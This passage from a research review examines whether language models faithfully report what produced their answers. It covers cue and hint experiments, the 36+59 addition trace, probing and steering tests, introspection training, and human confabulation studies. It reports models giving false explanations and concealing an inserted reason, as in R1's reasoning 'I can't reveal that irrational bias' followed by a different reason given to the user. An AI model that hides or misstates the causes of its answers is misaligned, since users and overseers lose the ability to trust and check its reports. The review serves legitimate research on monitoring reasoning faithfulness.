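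Many users see only the final answer, which tends to leave out more than the reasoning does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the cue. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and the reverse happened in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers.

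The word search is crude, because words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" can easily turn up for other reasons in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. A short answer may also omit the cue along with nearly everything else in the reasoning. But where the reasoning did discuss the cue, the model could read that discussion as it wrote the answer, so it didn't lack the information. When an early "no" exists only in the activations, the model has no such text to reread.

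Models may also report some influences much more readily than others. Young cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An early answer to an easy question is usually right, so it may be more like a helpful hint, which the model has little reason to mention.

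### Other reasons when someone asks

A model that leaves a cause out of its reasoning might still name it when asked. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this with 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers inserted a first-person passage into the model's reasoning, with an instruction to leave Einstein out and a reason for doing so. The reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name).

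The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, with 100 runs per request in each condition, for a total of 15,000 ordinary runs and 30,000 with an inserted passage. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. A reply counted as an acknowledgement only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Another model graded the replies and agreed with the majority of three human graders on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

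| Model | Left the item out, extreme reason | Acknowledged the extreme reason | Left the item out, plausible reason | Acknowledged the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | 5.1% | 56.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 91.9% | 17.9% | 92.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.2% | 1.0% | 86.1% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted passage, the models left the item out less than 1% of the time, so the passage changed their lists. When asked about the omission, they usually gave another reason, such as that the list was meant to cover a variety of fields.

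The acknowledgement rates may be too low, because Hao and colleagues give two accounts of when they asked the follow-up question: only when the item was missing from the model's list, or after all 30,000 altered runs. If they asked it after every run, they sometimes asked R1 why it hadn't mentioned something that was on its list. R1 could then have acknowledged the plausible reason up to 63% of the time when its list left the item out. The same correction would still leave every model below 20% for the extreme reason.

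When the inserted reason was plausible, some of the acknowledgements may be coincidences. One such reason was that Coca-Cola's marketing encourages people to consume too much sugar. A model asked why it left Coca-Cola off a list of famous drinks companies might offer a health reason anyway, without drawing on the inserted passage.

Qwen3 235B acknowledged the plausible kind of reason about four times as often as the other kind. Both were passages of text in the same place, so a model that could read one could presumably read the other. Lack of access can't easily explain the difference, so the content of the reason probably affected whether the model repeated it.

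Hao and colleagues' sample conversations support this. In one, R1's reasoning about the follow-up question referred to its earlier "personal resentment toward humanity" and included the line "I can't reveal that irrational bias." R1 then replied to the user that the list had focused on work from later in the century. It must have had access to the inserted passage, or it couldn't have referred to the resentment. In another conversation, its reasoning described the omission as "intentionally provocative" and didn't mention hiding anything. Whether replies like these are lies depends partly on whether the reasoning mentions hiding something.

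Both conversations began with an instruction saying that the model's reasoning was private and that the user couldn't see it without the model's permission. A model could take this as a reason not to repeat what it had written in its reasoning. The follow-up question was also only about why the item was missing, so the models could give another reason, as they did, without denying that a particular passage had influenced them. They might have acknowledged its influence more often if asked about the passage directly.

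R1's explanation also depended on who seemed to be responsible for the passage. In a case study of only one model and one request, the researchers used a passage telling R1 to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list of important presidents. When they put it in the user's message, R1 replied that it had left Lincoln out because the user had told it to. When they put it in the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation) or in the model's reasoning, R1 replied that it had chosen presidents by historical criteria that didn't favour Lincoln.

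Hao and colleagues also looked for signs of deception in Qwen3 8B's activations while it gave its explanations. Across the 50 requests, the highest correlations were 0.56 with a direction for sycophancy (a tendency to please the user) and 0.41 with one for dishonesty. These figures are weak evidence that the model represented its replies as false, because they are maximums and the researchers don't compare them with values from truthful explanations.

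### Methods the model did not use

The best-known example of a model misdescribing its method is Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this calculation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a substitute for the model whose MLPs consist of interpretable features, such as one that responds to sums ending in 5, and mapped how these features influenced one another on the way to the answer.

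The model estimated the size of the sum and worked out its last digit in parallel. For the estimate, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a total near 92. For the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as when the model was given only the sum, so the chat setting hadn't made the model switch to the school method.

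Part of the reply is close to the truth, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 using something like a memorised table of one-digit sums. But the reply describes carrying a 1 and adding the tens, whereas the researchers found that the model estimated the total.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its own way of adding because that helped it predict the right numbers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, describes Claude as seemingly "unaware" of its strategy. If Lindsey and colleagues are right, the model would describe the school method however it had added the numbers. If it had carried the 1, that description would be accurate but still not based on what the model had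 done.

This is a single exchange with one model from 2024, and the researchers chose their examples from cases where the method worked. They say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does, so they may have missed a carrying mechanism. But they have evidence that the path for the last digit matters. The same features helped the model predict the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

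The model may also have treated "how did you get that?" as a request to show how the sum works. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 might likewise explain it as 7 × 10 minus 7 × 2. That is a good explanation of why the answer is right, but "I subtracted 14 from 70" would be a false account of how they got it.

Anthropic mentions a similar case in which Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number. Claude said it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one inside the model. This is weaker evidence than the sum, because the researchers' tools miss much of what a model does, and they hadn't identified another method that Claude used.

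### A cause is not an order

These studies show that models leave out or misdescribe what produced their answers, but they don't show when the answers formed. For example, the professor's remark in the 221 question could influence a model in two ways. The model could settle on "prime" as soon as it reads the remark and write its divisions afterwards. Or it could divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 without having settled on an answer, then stop before trying 13 because of the remark. The remark causes the answer in both cases, and the stated reasoning may not mention it in either. A cue study would count both as the same failure, although the answer came before the reasoning only in the first.

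A model can also correctly identify what caused its answer but get the order of events wrong. In the first run, it might say that it worked through the divisions, couldn't decide, and then trusted the professor. A researcher checking whether the model acknowledged the cue would count this as a success.

In one example from Anthropic's experiment with rewards for wrong answers, the model's reasoning favoured the correct answer, then abruptly switched to the answer in the cue without justification. The cue very probably caused the switch, but the text doesn't show whether the model had settled on the wrong answer from the start or only when it wrote that answer down.

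Hao and colleagues' experiment shows nearly the reverse of post-hoc reasoning. The models read the inserted reason before they wrote their lists, and it changed what they wrote. Their later explanations were false because they gave other reasons in place of the inserted one.

The reply about 36 + 59 misstates the order of steps within the calculation. It describes them as happening one after another, but the model followed two paths in parallel. The reply couldn't mislead anyone about whether the answer came before the explanation, because the model had already given the answer when the user asked for an explanation.

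The acknowledgement rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would correctly report that its answer came first. An early answer could be harder to report than a cue, because the cue is in the text while the answer may exist only in the activations. It could also be easier to report, because a model has less reason to hide that it recognised 221 at once than to hide that it used a stolen answer key.

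No published study appears to have asked models directly whether their answer came before their reasoning and scored the replies against a probe. In a related study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), researchers asked models how confident they were in an answer and later gave them the chance to abstain. The models' stated confidence matched their later commitment better than it matched whether the answer was correct. Asking about confidence may therefore partly reveal how committed a model is, but not when it became committed.

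Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, came closer to testing whether the answer precedes the reasoning. Jo told Qwen3 8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. For 22 of the runs, Jo passed some of the model's activations to a second model, which other researchers had trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. This decoder answered "walk" for 15 of the 22 runs (68%) when given activations from just before the recommendation, compared with 17% of the time for activations from unrelated prompts.

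The decoder also answered "walk" in five of the six runs that ended with "drive", which suggests that the model first leaned towards walking and then changed its answer. But the sample is very small, and the readings didn't become significantly stronger as the reasoning went on, so they don't show when the leaning formed. Jo also questioned the decoder, not the model that had given the recommendation.

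The decoder's answers depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question. Jo tested the decoder on 16 runs that recommended walking, and included the activations at the recommendation, where the answer should have been easy to read. The decoder got 2 of the 16 right when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give, and 11 right from the same activations when Jo asked whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". A model asked about its own earlier state may be just as sensitive to wording.

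## Whether the explanation draws on what produced the answer

Suppose a model calls 221 prime because the prompt says a professor thinks so, then explains its answer without mentioning the professor. The remark may not have affected the explanation, and the model may have made up a case for "prime". Or the remark may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it, for example by leading the model to leave out the division by 13.

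Both can produce the same text, so reading more transcripts won't tell them apart. Removing the remark and asking again doesn't help much, because the model would then probably answer "not prime" and have a different answer to explain. A researcher has to hold the answer fixed and look at what happens inside the model as it explains.

The model has a basis for reporting the remark accurately only if something about the remark reaches the explanation. Even then, the model might use the remark without representing it as the cause of its answer. The same is true of an early "no" that the model doesn't mention.

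### What counts as using a cause

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for this question. It distinguishes four properties that are easy to confuse: present, attributed, perturbable and causally used, where none of the first three guarantees the last.

In the 221 example, the professor's remark is present if a probe can detect it in the activations while the model explains itself. A probe almost certainly can, since the remark is still in the prompt. The remark's effect is attributed if a few of the model's components account for most of it, but those components may matter for producing any fluent text. The explanation is perturbable if it changes when a researcher inserts activations from the moment the model answered, but inserted activations can disturb a model regardless of what they represent.

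The remark is causally used only if its content makes a difference. Suppose a researcher replaces the model's internal trace of "the professor thinks it's prime" with a trace of "the professor thinks it isn't". The explanation should shift towards what the model would have written after the other remark, and it should shift more than it does after a comparable edit that carries no information about the professor. In symbols:

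specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0)

Here I_C is the edit to the cue's trace, I_0 is the comparable edit, and Δ measures how far an edit moves the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation. Δ is scaled so that changing the cue in the prompt gives Δ = 1.

### A cue that models follow and rarely mention

To apply the standard, Eftekharizadeh needed a cause known to affect the answer. The study put one sentence before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." The named option was always wrong. The three main models chose it about 22% of the time without the sentence, and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it.

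Each model then had to complete the line "Why did you choose (X)? Because". In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert. Qwen3 8B did so in 6.4%, but it mentioned the expert more often when it had resisted the cue (16.7% of explanations) than when it had followed it (3.1%).

These rates may be too low, because the explanations were cut off after 48 tokens. Eftekharizadeh searched 8,464 of them for mentions that the automatic count had missed and found eight, seven of them in explanations that ended just before the word for the expert. An explanation that would have mentioned the expert two sentences later is still counted as not mentioning the expert.

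The experiment also had to keep the answer constant, so the prompt always told the model that it had chosen X. When it had chosen something else, the model was justifying an answer it had never given. To see whether the cue mattered, Eftekharizadeh compared prompts in which the expert named X with prompts in which the expert named a different wrong option. This comparison changes two things at once, because in the second set of prompts the expert also disagrees with the answer the model has to explain.

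### Three tests and their controls

The attribution test switches off or replaces components one at a time and checks whether a few of them account for most of the cue's effect. It had worked well on the answer in an earlier trial with a different cue, where 24 of Qwen3 1.7B's 476 components accounted for 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as randomly chosen components of the same kind from the same layers. For the explanation, the ratio was 2.42 on one set of questions but 1.85 on another, below the required 2. The effect was also too small compared with its variation across questions.

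For the second test, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the moment the model answered into the calculation that produces the explanation. This shifted the explanation by 0.194, but activations from a run in which the expert had named the other option shifted it by 0.189. Nearly all of the shift therefore came from inserting foreign activations, regardless of which option they concerned, so it is little evidence that the explanation draws on the earlier state.

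The third test resembles the steering experiments described earlier. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in the activations that distinguish which option the expert named. They fitted very well, explaining 94% to 97% of the variation between prompts that differed only in the cue. The next step was to erase the relevant direction, v, from the activations at the last token before the answer, a position the model can read from when it later explains itself:

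h̃ = h − (h · v)v

In Llama 3.2 3B, the erasure moved the explanation only 0.28% as much as changing the cue would. This was still the largest effect of the cue in the study, and it was reliably larger than the effect of erasing a random direction typical of the model's activations.

As a control, Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels that recorded which option the expert had named, separately for each question, and fitted a new direction in the same way. The new direction could not represent the named option, yet erasing it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, when the standard required clearly less than half. Most of the apparent evidence therefore came from fitting and erasing a direction. The two edits were about the same size, so a larger edit doesn't explain the result. The control isn't perfect, because scrambling the labels also changed which options the procedure compared with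 each other.

This should make readers a little more cautious about other steering results. Cox and colleagues also compared their steering with random directions, and a direction fitted to scrambled labels would have been a harder test. But their effects were much larger than these.

| Model | Rise in choosing the named wrong option | Explanations naming the expert | Largest effect of editing the cue direction | Problem |
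|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | None detected | No effect to interpret |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 0.28% | Scrambled labels reproduced most of it |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | About 0.01% | Negligible, and the edits differed in size |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.7 points | At most 1.8% | About 0.05% | Met the standard, but the edits differed in size |

Eftekharizadeh tested Llama 3.2 1B after the other models, and it met the standard when the edit replaced the trace of one cue with that of the other. But that edit was about three times as large as the one along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as the one along the random direction, so its size, rather than the cue's content, could explain the result.

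The same model shows that finding information in a model's activations is only weak evidence that the model uses it. The cue influenced its answers less than half as often as it influenced Llama 3.2 3B's, but the named option was almost as easy to recover from its activations (94% of the variation, compared with 96%).

### Why the verdict is "not established"

Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal access is "not established", following a rule fixed before analysing the final test data. A failed test shows only that one kind of edit, at one place in the model, produced no good evidence of access. The explanation might still draw on the cue through several positions at once, through components outside the tested set, or in a form that a single direction can't capture.

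This matters because of the choice of layer. Eftekharizadeh edited the layer where the named option was easiest to recover, which was the second or third layer in the two models whose layers the study gives. That early in the network, the activations probably still hold something close to a copy of the expert's sentence, and the decision that the sentence led to may form much later. Choosing the layer where edits worked best would instead have biased the test towards a positive result.

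The edits also left the expert's sentence in the prompt, so the model could reread it while explaining its answer. The explanation must respond to that sentence to some extent, because the scale depends on what happens when the sentence changes. The results are therefore better evidence about whether the explanation reuses the trace left when the model answered than about whether it uses the cue at all. An early "no" on 221 would be a cleaner test in this respect, because the prompt doesn't contain that answer.

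Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive result with another method in their study of chain of thought, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They compared the activations of five small open models when the models answered a question directly and when they answered it after reasoning. To do this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Removing the features that were active in both cases substantially lowered the probability of the direct answer, whereas removing the same number of other active features barely changed it. The difference remained when the researchers matched the size of the edits.

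The overlap predicted this effect poorly. Cases with more overlap than usual were only 8% more likely than average to show a larger effect than usual. Some features that mattered had no counterpart in the written reasoning, which is direct evidence that models can use information without mentioning it.

But Wang and colleagues read both sets of activations at the position of the answer and kept only the questions on which the two answers agreed. The shared features may therefore mostly represent the answer the model was about to give. Their result shows that a model relies on similar information with and without written reasoning, but not that the sentences of the reasoning draw on that information.

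### Information that a probe can find

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, provide the strongest evidence that a model's activations can reveal that a hint swayed it. From such evidence, one might conclude that the model knows this and isn't saying so. They study motivated reasoning, in which a model argues for an answer that a hint pushed it towards. They gave three open models multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as an expert's opinion or a tag marking one option as correct. They labelled a model's reasoning motivated if it switched to the hinted option, aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway, and resistant if it kept its own answer.

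The researchers removed the cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint, then trained probes to tell the rest apart. Before the model wrote anything, the probes identified the motivated cases with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. When the task was only to separate motivated from aligned cases, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the entire chain of thought. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

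Another probe predicted which option the hint had named. In Qwen3 8B, on one set of questions with an expert's opinion as the hint, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to nearly the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Probes at the end of the reasoning also recovered the hint accurately when the model had rejected it, so they can't have been detecting only the answer the model was about to give.

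None of this shows that the models knew they were rationalizing. Whether reasoning counts as "motivated" depends on what the model would have done without the hint, which the researchers learned by running it a second time. They then trained the probes on thousands of examples labelled this way, but the model had no access to the second run or the labels.

The probes may also have detected something simpler than motivated reasoning. A hint is more likely to sway a model that is unsure of the answer, so a probe that detected uncertainty would often predict a switch. At the end of the reasoning, a probe could do well by detecting that the model's own preference conflicted with the hint. A model could have an uncertain preference and a memory of the hint without representing the hint as the reason for its answer.

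In Eftekharizadeh's terms, the information is present. To show that it is more than present, researchers could change the features the probes rely on and see whether the model becomes more likely to mention the hint or hedge its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features those are and whether they play any part in motivated reasoning. Their probes are useful for monitoring either way, because monitoring doesn't require the model to know anything about itself.

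### What a statement of confidence tracks

What a model says about itself can also depend on a state other than the one it seems to describe. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports that, across eight models, stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer or withdraw it better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUC. "Commitment" here means standing by an answer, not settling on one during the reasoning. Yet a model that says it is 90% confident seems to be estimating how likely its answer is to be right.

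Gemma 4 31B's activations showed a similar difference. Just after the model had answered, and before it was told it could withdraw the answer, a probe predicted whether it would do so with an AUC of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was right reached only 0.66. Steering along a direction linked specifically to stated confidence changed how often the model withdrew its answers. This state therefore appears to affect the model's behavior, unlike the information in Mirtaheri and Belkin's study.

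A model that says it was sure about 221 before it began dividing might therefore be reporting a readiness to defend the answer that formed only later. The probe's AUC for the later decision was only 0.68 at the end of the question, before Gemma had answered. Gemma didn't reason in writing in this experiment, so the state might form at a different point in a model that does.

A smaller behavioural study also suggests that a model's confidence carries information that its argument doesn't. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed eight models documents that contradicted facts they might have learned in training. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two different instructions, but its two chains of thought were 96% as similar as those for questions on which its answer stayed the same. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed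 the same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki both when it partly accepted that he was a politician and when it rejected the claim.

On obscure subjects, the models' stated confidence correlated only weakly (0.13) with whether they had known the fact beforehand. Giving similar reasoning for different decisions isn't necessarily unfaithful, since a model can reasonably weigh the same facts differently when its instructions change. But anyone reading those chains of thought would struggle to tell what had changed the decision.

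### Training models to report what guides their choices

The models in these studies had little or no training in describing their own processing. If training could teach them to do this, their usual failure to mention what caused their answers might reflect a missing skill rather than a permanent limit. A good test of this requires a fact about the model that researchers know precisely and the model can't guess.

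Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such facts by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini random preferences. They trained the models to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat, and each option differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The character always preferred the option o with the higher score:

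score(o) = Σ w_i o_i

Here o_i is the option's value on attribute i, and w_i is a random weight between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 choices for each character but never the weights. A character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not use common sense to guess its preferences.

The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave to each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original models' reports had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences the models already had.

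The models made their choices and gave their reports in separate conversations, so they couldn't infer the weights by rereading their choices. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices may have separately taught the models to choose for Macbeth and to describe his taste. The description would then be accurate without depending on whatever produces the choices.

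Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside an open model, Qwen3 32B, to see whether its reports drew on what produced its choices. They trained it on similar choices but never on reports. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the characters' preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. For much of its training, the model had preferences that guided its choices but couldn't report them accurately.

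The change seems to depend on where in the network the preferences are. When the researchers removed, one layer at a time, what the model had learned, the version with accurate reports lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the other version. In the smaller Qwen3 14B, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers led to much more accurate reports than training later layers as well. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that preferences must be available early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use them. The order of the layers similarly limits access to an early answer.

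To compare deciding with reporting, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the preferences of the same new character, one starting from the 1,000-step version and the other from the 3,000-step version. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to deciding and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. The components that mattered most for reporting were around layer 38 in both groups. Those that mattered most for deciding were also around layer 38 in the accurate models, but around layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

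They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the full effect. This is the best evidence so far that an accurate self-report can share its causes with the behaviour it describes.

The evidence has limits, some of which the researchers point out. The two groups' similarity scores differ on average but overlap too much to classify a single model. A model with accurate reports and low similarity might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", one that reports its preferences correctly through an unrelated process. Every accurate model in this comparison was also built on the version with more training, so some of the added similarity could come from the training itself. The ability also isn't general, since Qwen3 models with 4 and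 8 billion parameters learned to choose well but their reports were negatively correlated with their choices. Nobody has explained why.

Reporting a preference for low ceilings is also very different from reporting the order of events in a conversation. The preference is stored in the model's parameters and is the same in every conversation, but whether a "no" came before the divisions depends on what happened in one run. A model could learn to report all its preferences accurately and still be unable to say when it reached an answer.

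### Training models to predict the effect of a hint

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, come closer to examining particular answers. They gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B", and trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. Removing it changed the answer in about half of the cases.

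The trained copy of Qwen was completely right 83.4% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same task, predicted Qwen's behavior correctly 58.1% of the time. Without training, Qwen was completely right only 8.9% of the time and predicted that the answer would change in 8.6% of cases. Training can therefore turn a model that almost always predicts that a hint won't change its answer into one that usually predicts the hint's effect correctly.

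Li and colleagues trained only the copy, so the model that explains differs slightly from the one that answers. The copy may also have succeeded by self-simulation, which Binder and colleagues proposed as an explanation for their own results. It could predict what it would answer without the hint and compare that with the hinted option. This would let it report the hint's influence correctly without detecting any trace of it.

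In another of their tasks, models described what particular features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0, which isn't a significant difference. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse. The advantage seems to come from having activations similar to those of the model under study, which a closely related model can also have.

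A model trained in this way also resembles a probe. In both cases, researchers establish the right answers from outside the model and train a system to produce them from information inside it. Success shows that the information can be extracted, in this case by the model itself, but not that the original model used it when explaining its answers. The original model's frequent denials suggest that it didn't.

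### Models whose reasoning is known to come second

Researchers could train models to report whether their answer came before their reasoning, as Li and colleagues did with hints, but the training would need examples where the order is already known. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, built a model that could supply some. They trained OLMo 3 7B Think on three kinds of problem, including calendar arithmetic, with 5,000 examples of each. Each prompt gave the correct answer, and the model learned to write out the usual reasoning anyway. When the answer isn't given, the same problems usually require reasoning. Qwen3 4B, another small model, solved at most 18% of them without reasoning and more than 90% with it.

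Liu and colleagues wanted to test a measure of whether reasoning is needed, which they call necessity:

necessity = (log p_with − log p_without) / −(log p_with + log p_without)

Here p_with is the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, and p_without is the probability when the model has to skip the reasoning. Necessity near 1 means that the answer depends heavily on the reasoning, and near 0 means that it doesn't. As training went on, necessity fell compared with a model that had learned the same problems in the normal way. The drop is unsurprising because the prompt supplied the answer whether or not the model reasoned, but it confirms that the measure detects reasoning written after the fact.

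Asking these models whether the answer or the reasoning came first would be too easy a test, because the answer is in the prompt and any reader could see that it came first. The training prompts also asked for "plausible reasoning" to support the answer. A fair test would need an early answer that exists only inside the model, for instance because the model had memorised the answers to some problems but not to others that look just like them.

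## What people know about the order of their own decisions and reasons

Psychologists have found that healthy people, and not only neurological patients, confabulate, which means they give a false account of themselves without knowing it is false. In most of the experiments, something influenced a person's choice and the person named a different cause. A few concern the order of events, which a model would have to report correctly to say whether its "no" on 221 came before the divisions.

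### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known experiments are in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no.

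In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. For some words, though, more students claimed an influence than had probably been influenced, so agreeing was poor evidence that a student knew what had affected their answer.

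Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their decisions by judging which causes are plausible, without consulting any memory of how they decided. If so, an outsider should explain those decisions just as accurately. To test this, women read a job application, rated the applicant on four qualities, and said how much each of five facts had affected each rating. One fact was that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Observers who knew only a brief description of each fact guessed its effects. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94, and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For the other three qualities, the readers' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the observers were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is no evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's.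 Researchers now apply much the same test of privileged access to language models.

Nisbett and Wilson themselves raised some of the objections to their work. The word pairs may have been only one of several causes, so a student who said they named Tide because they liked the box may have correctly identified a more important one. The shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that their data don't hold up once one allows for participants responding to what the experiment seemed to demand.

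The shoppers' explanations may also have been partly right. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people look from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen everything. Someone who did this might have come to see the last pair as sheerer. "It was sheerer" would then be a true account of the final step, but would leave out why the pair seemed sheerer.

### Explaining what the other hemisphere did

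Some patients have explained their own actions without having access to the cause. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main connection between the two hemispheres of their brains. After this surgery, each hemisphere receives only the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left one can speak. In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, which his left hemisphere had not seen. When they asked him about the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

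The patient can't have been hiding his real reason, because his speaking hemisphere had never received the snowy scene. A language model is in a similar position when a chat system has deleted its reasoning, or when another model wrote the earlier part of the conversation, because it has to explain text without access to how that text was produced. But when a model answers an ordinary follow-up question, it still has access to its earlier activations, so a false explanation must have some other cause.

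### Defending a choice one didn't make

The shovel explanation is obviously wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, argue that research on ordinary people had stalled because nobody knew what a genuine report of one's reasons looks like, so researchers had nothing to compare a suspect report with. They therefore asked people to explain some choices they had made and some they hadn't.

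Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, introduced a method for testing whether people notice when their choice is swapped for the alternative. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers counted every later sign of detection. They noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. The researchers called the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

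Some participants praised features that only the swapped face had, which can't have been their reasons for choosing the other one. A few instead gave reasons that fit the original face, saying they had chosen a solemn face because she smiled, so they evidently retained something of the original choice. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped and real choices equally emotional, detailed and confident. The 2006 study, with 80 new participants, compared the wording of 391 explanations and again found very few differences between the two kinds.

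If people give similar explanations for choices they made and choices they didn't, they aren't necessarily making up both. Someone asked why they chose a face may simply look at it and say what is attractive about it, which would produce similar answers in both cases. For a real choice, the answer could still name what had attracted them.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that some participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. Later evidence is less clear. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites a 2025 study of people's pupils which suggests that some of them detect the swap without saying so. Wu also ran a version in which 50 people chose the better of two AI-written replies and sometimes had to justify the one they had rejected. They objected to 18 of 200 swaps (9%). However, 69 of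 the justifications fitted the reply they had originally chosen, 42 fitted the swapped one, and most of the others were too vague to classify. So people who didn't object weren't necessarily confabulating, and only about a fifth of these swaps led to a clear confabulation.

### Getting the order wrong

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, people reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version rated his accent, appearance and mannerisms as irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and said that his accent, appearance and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

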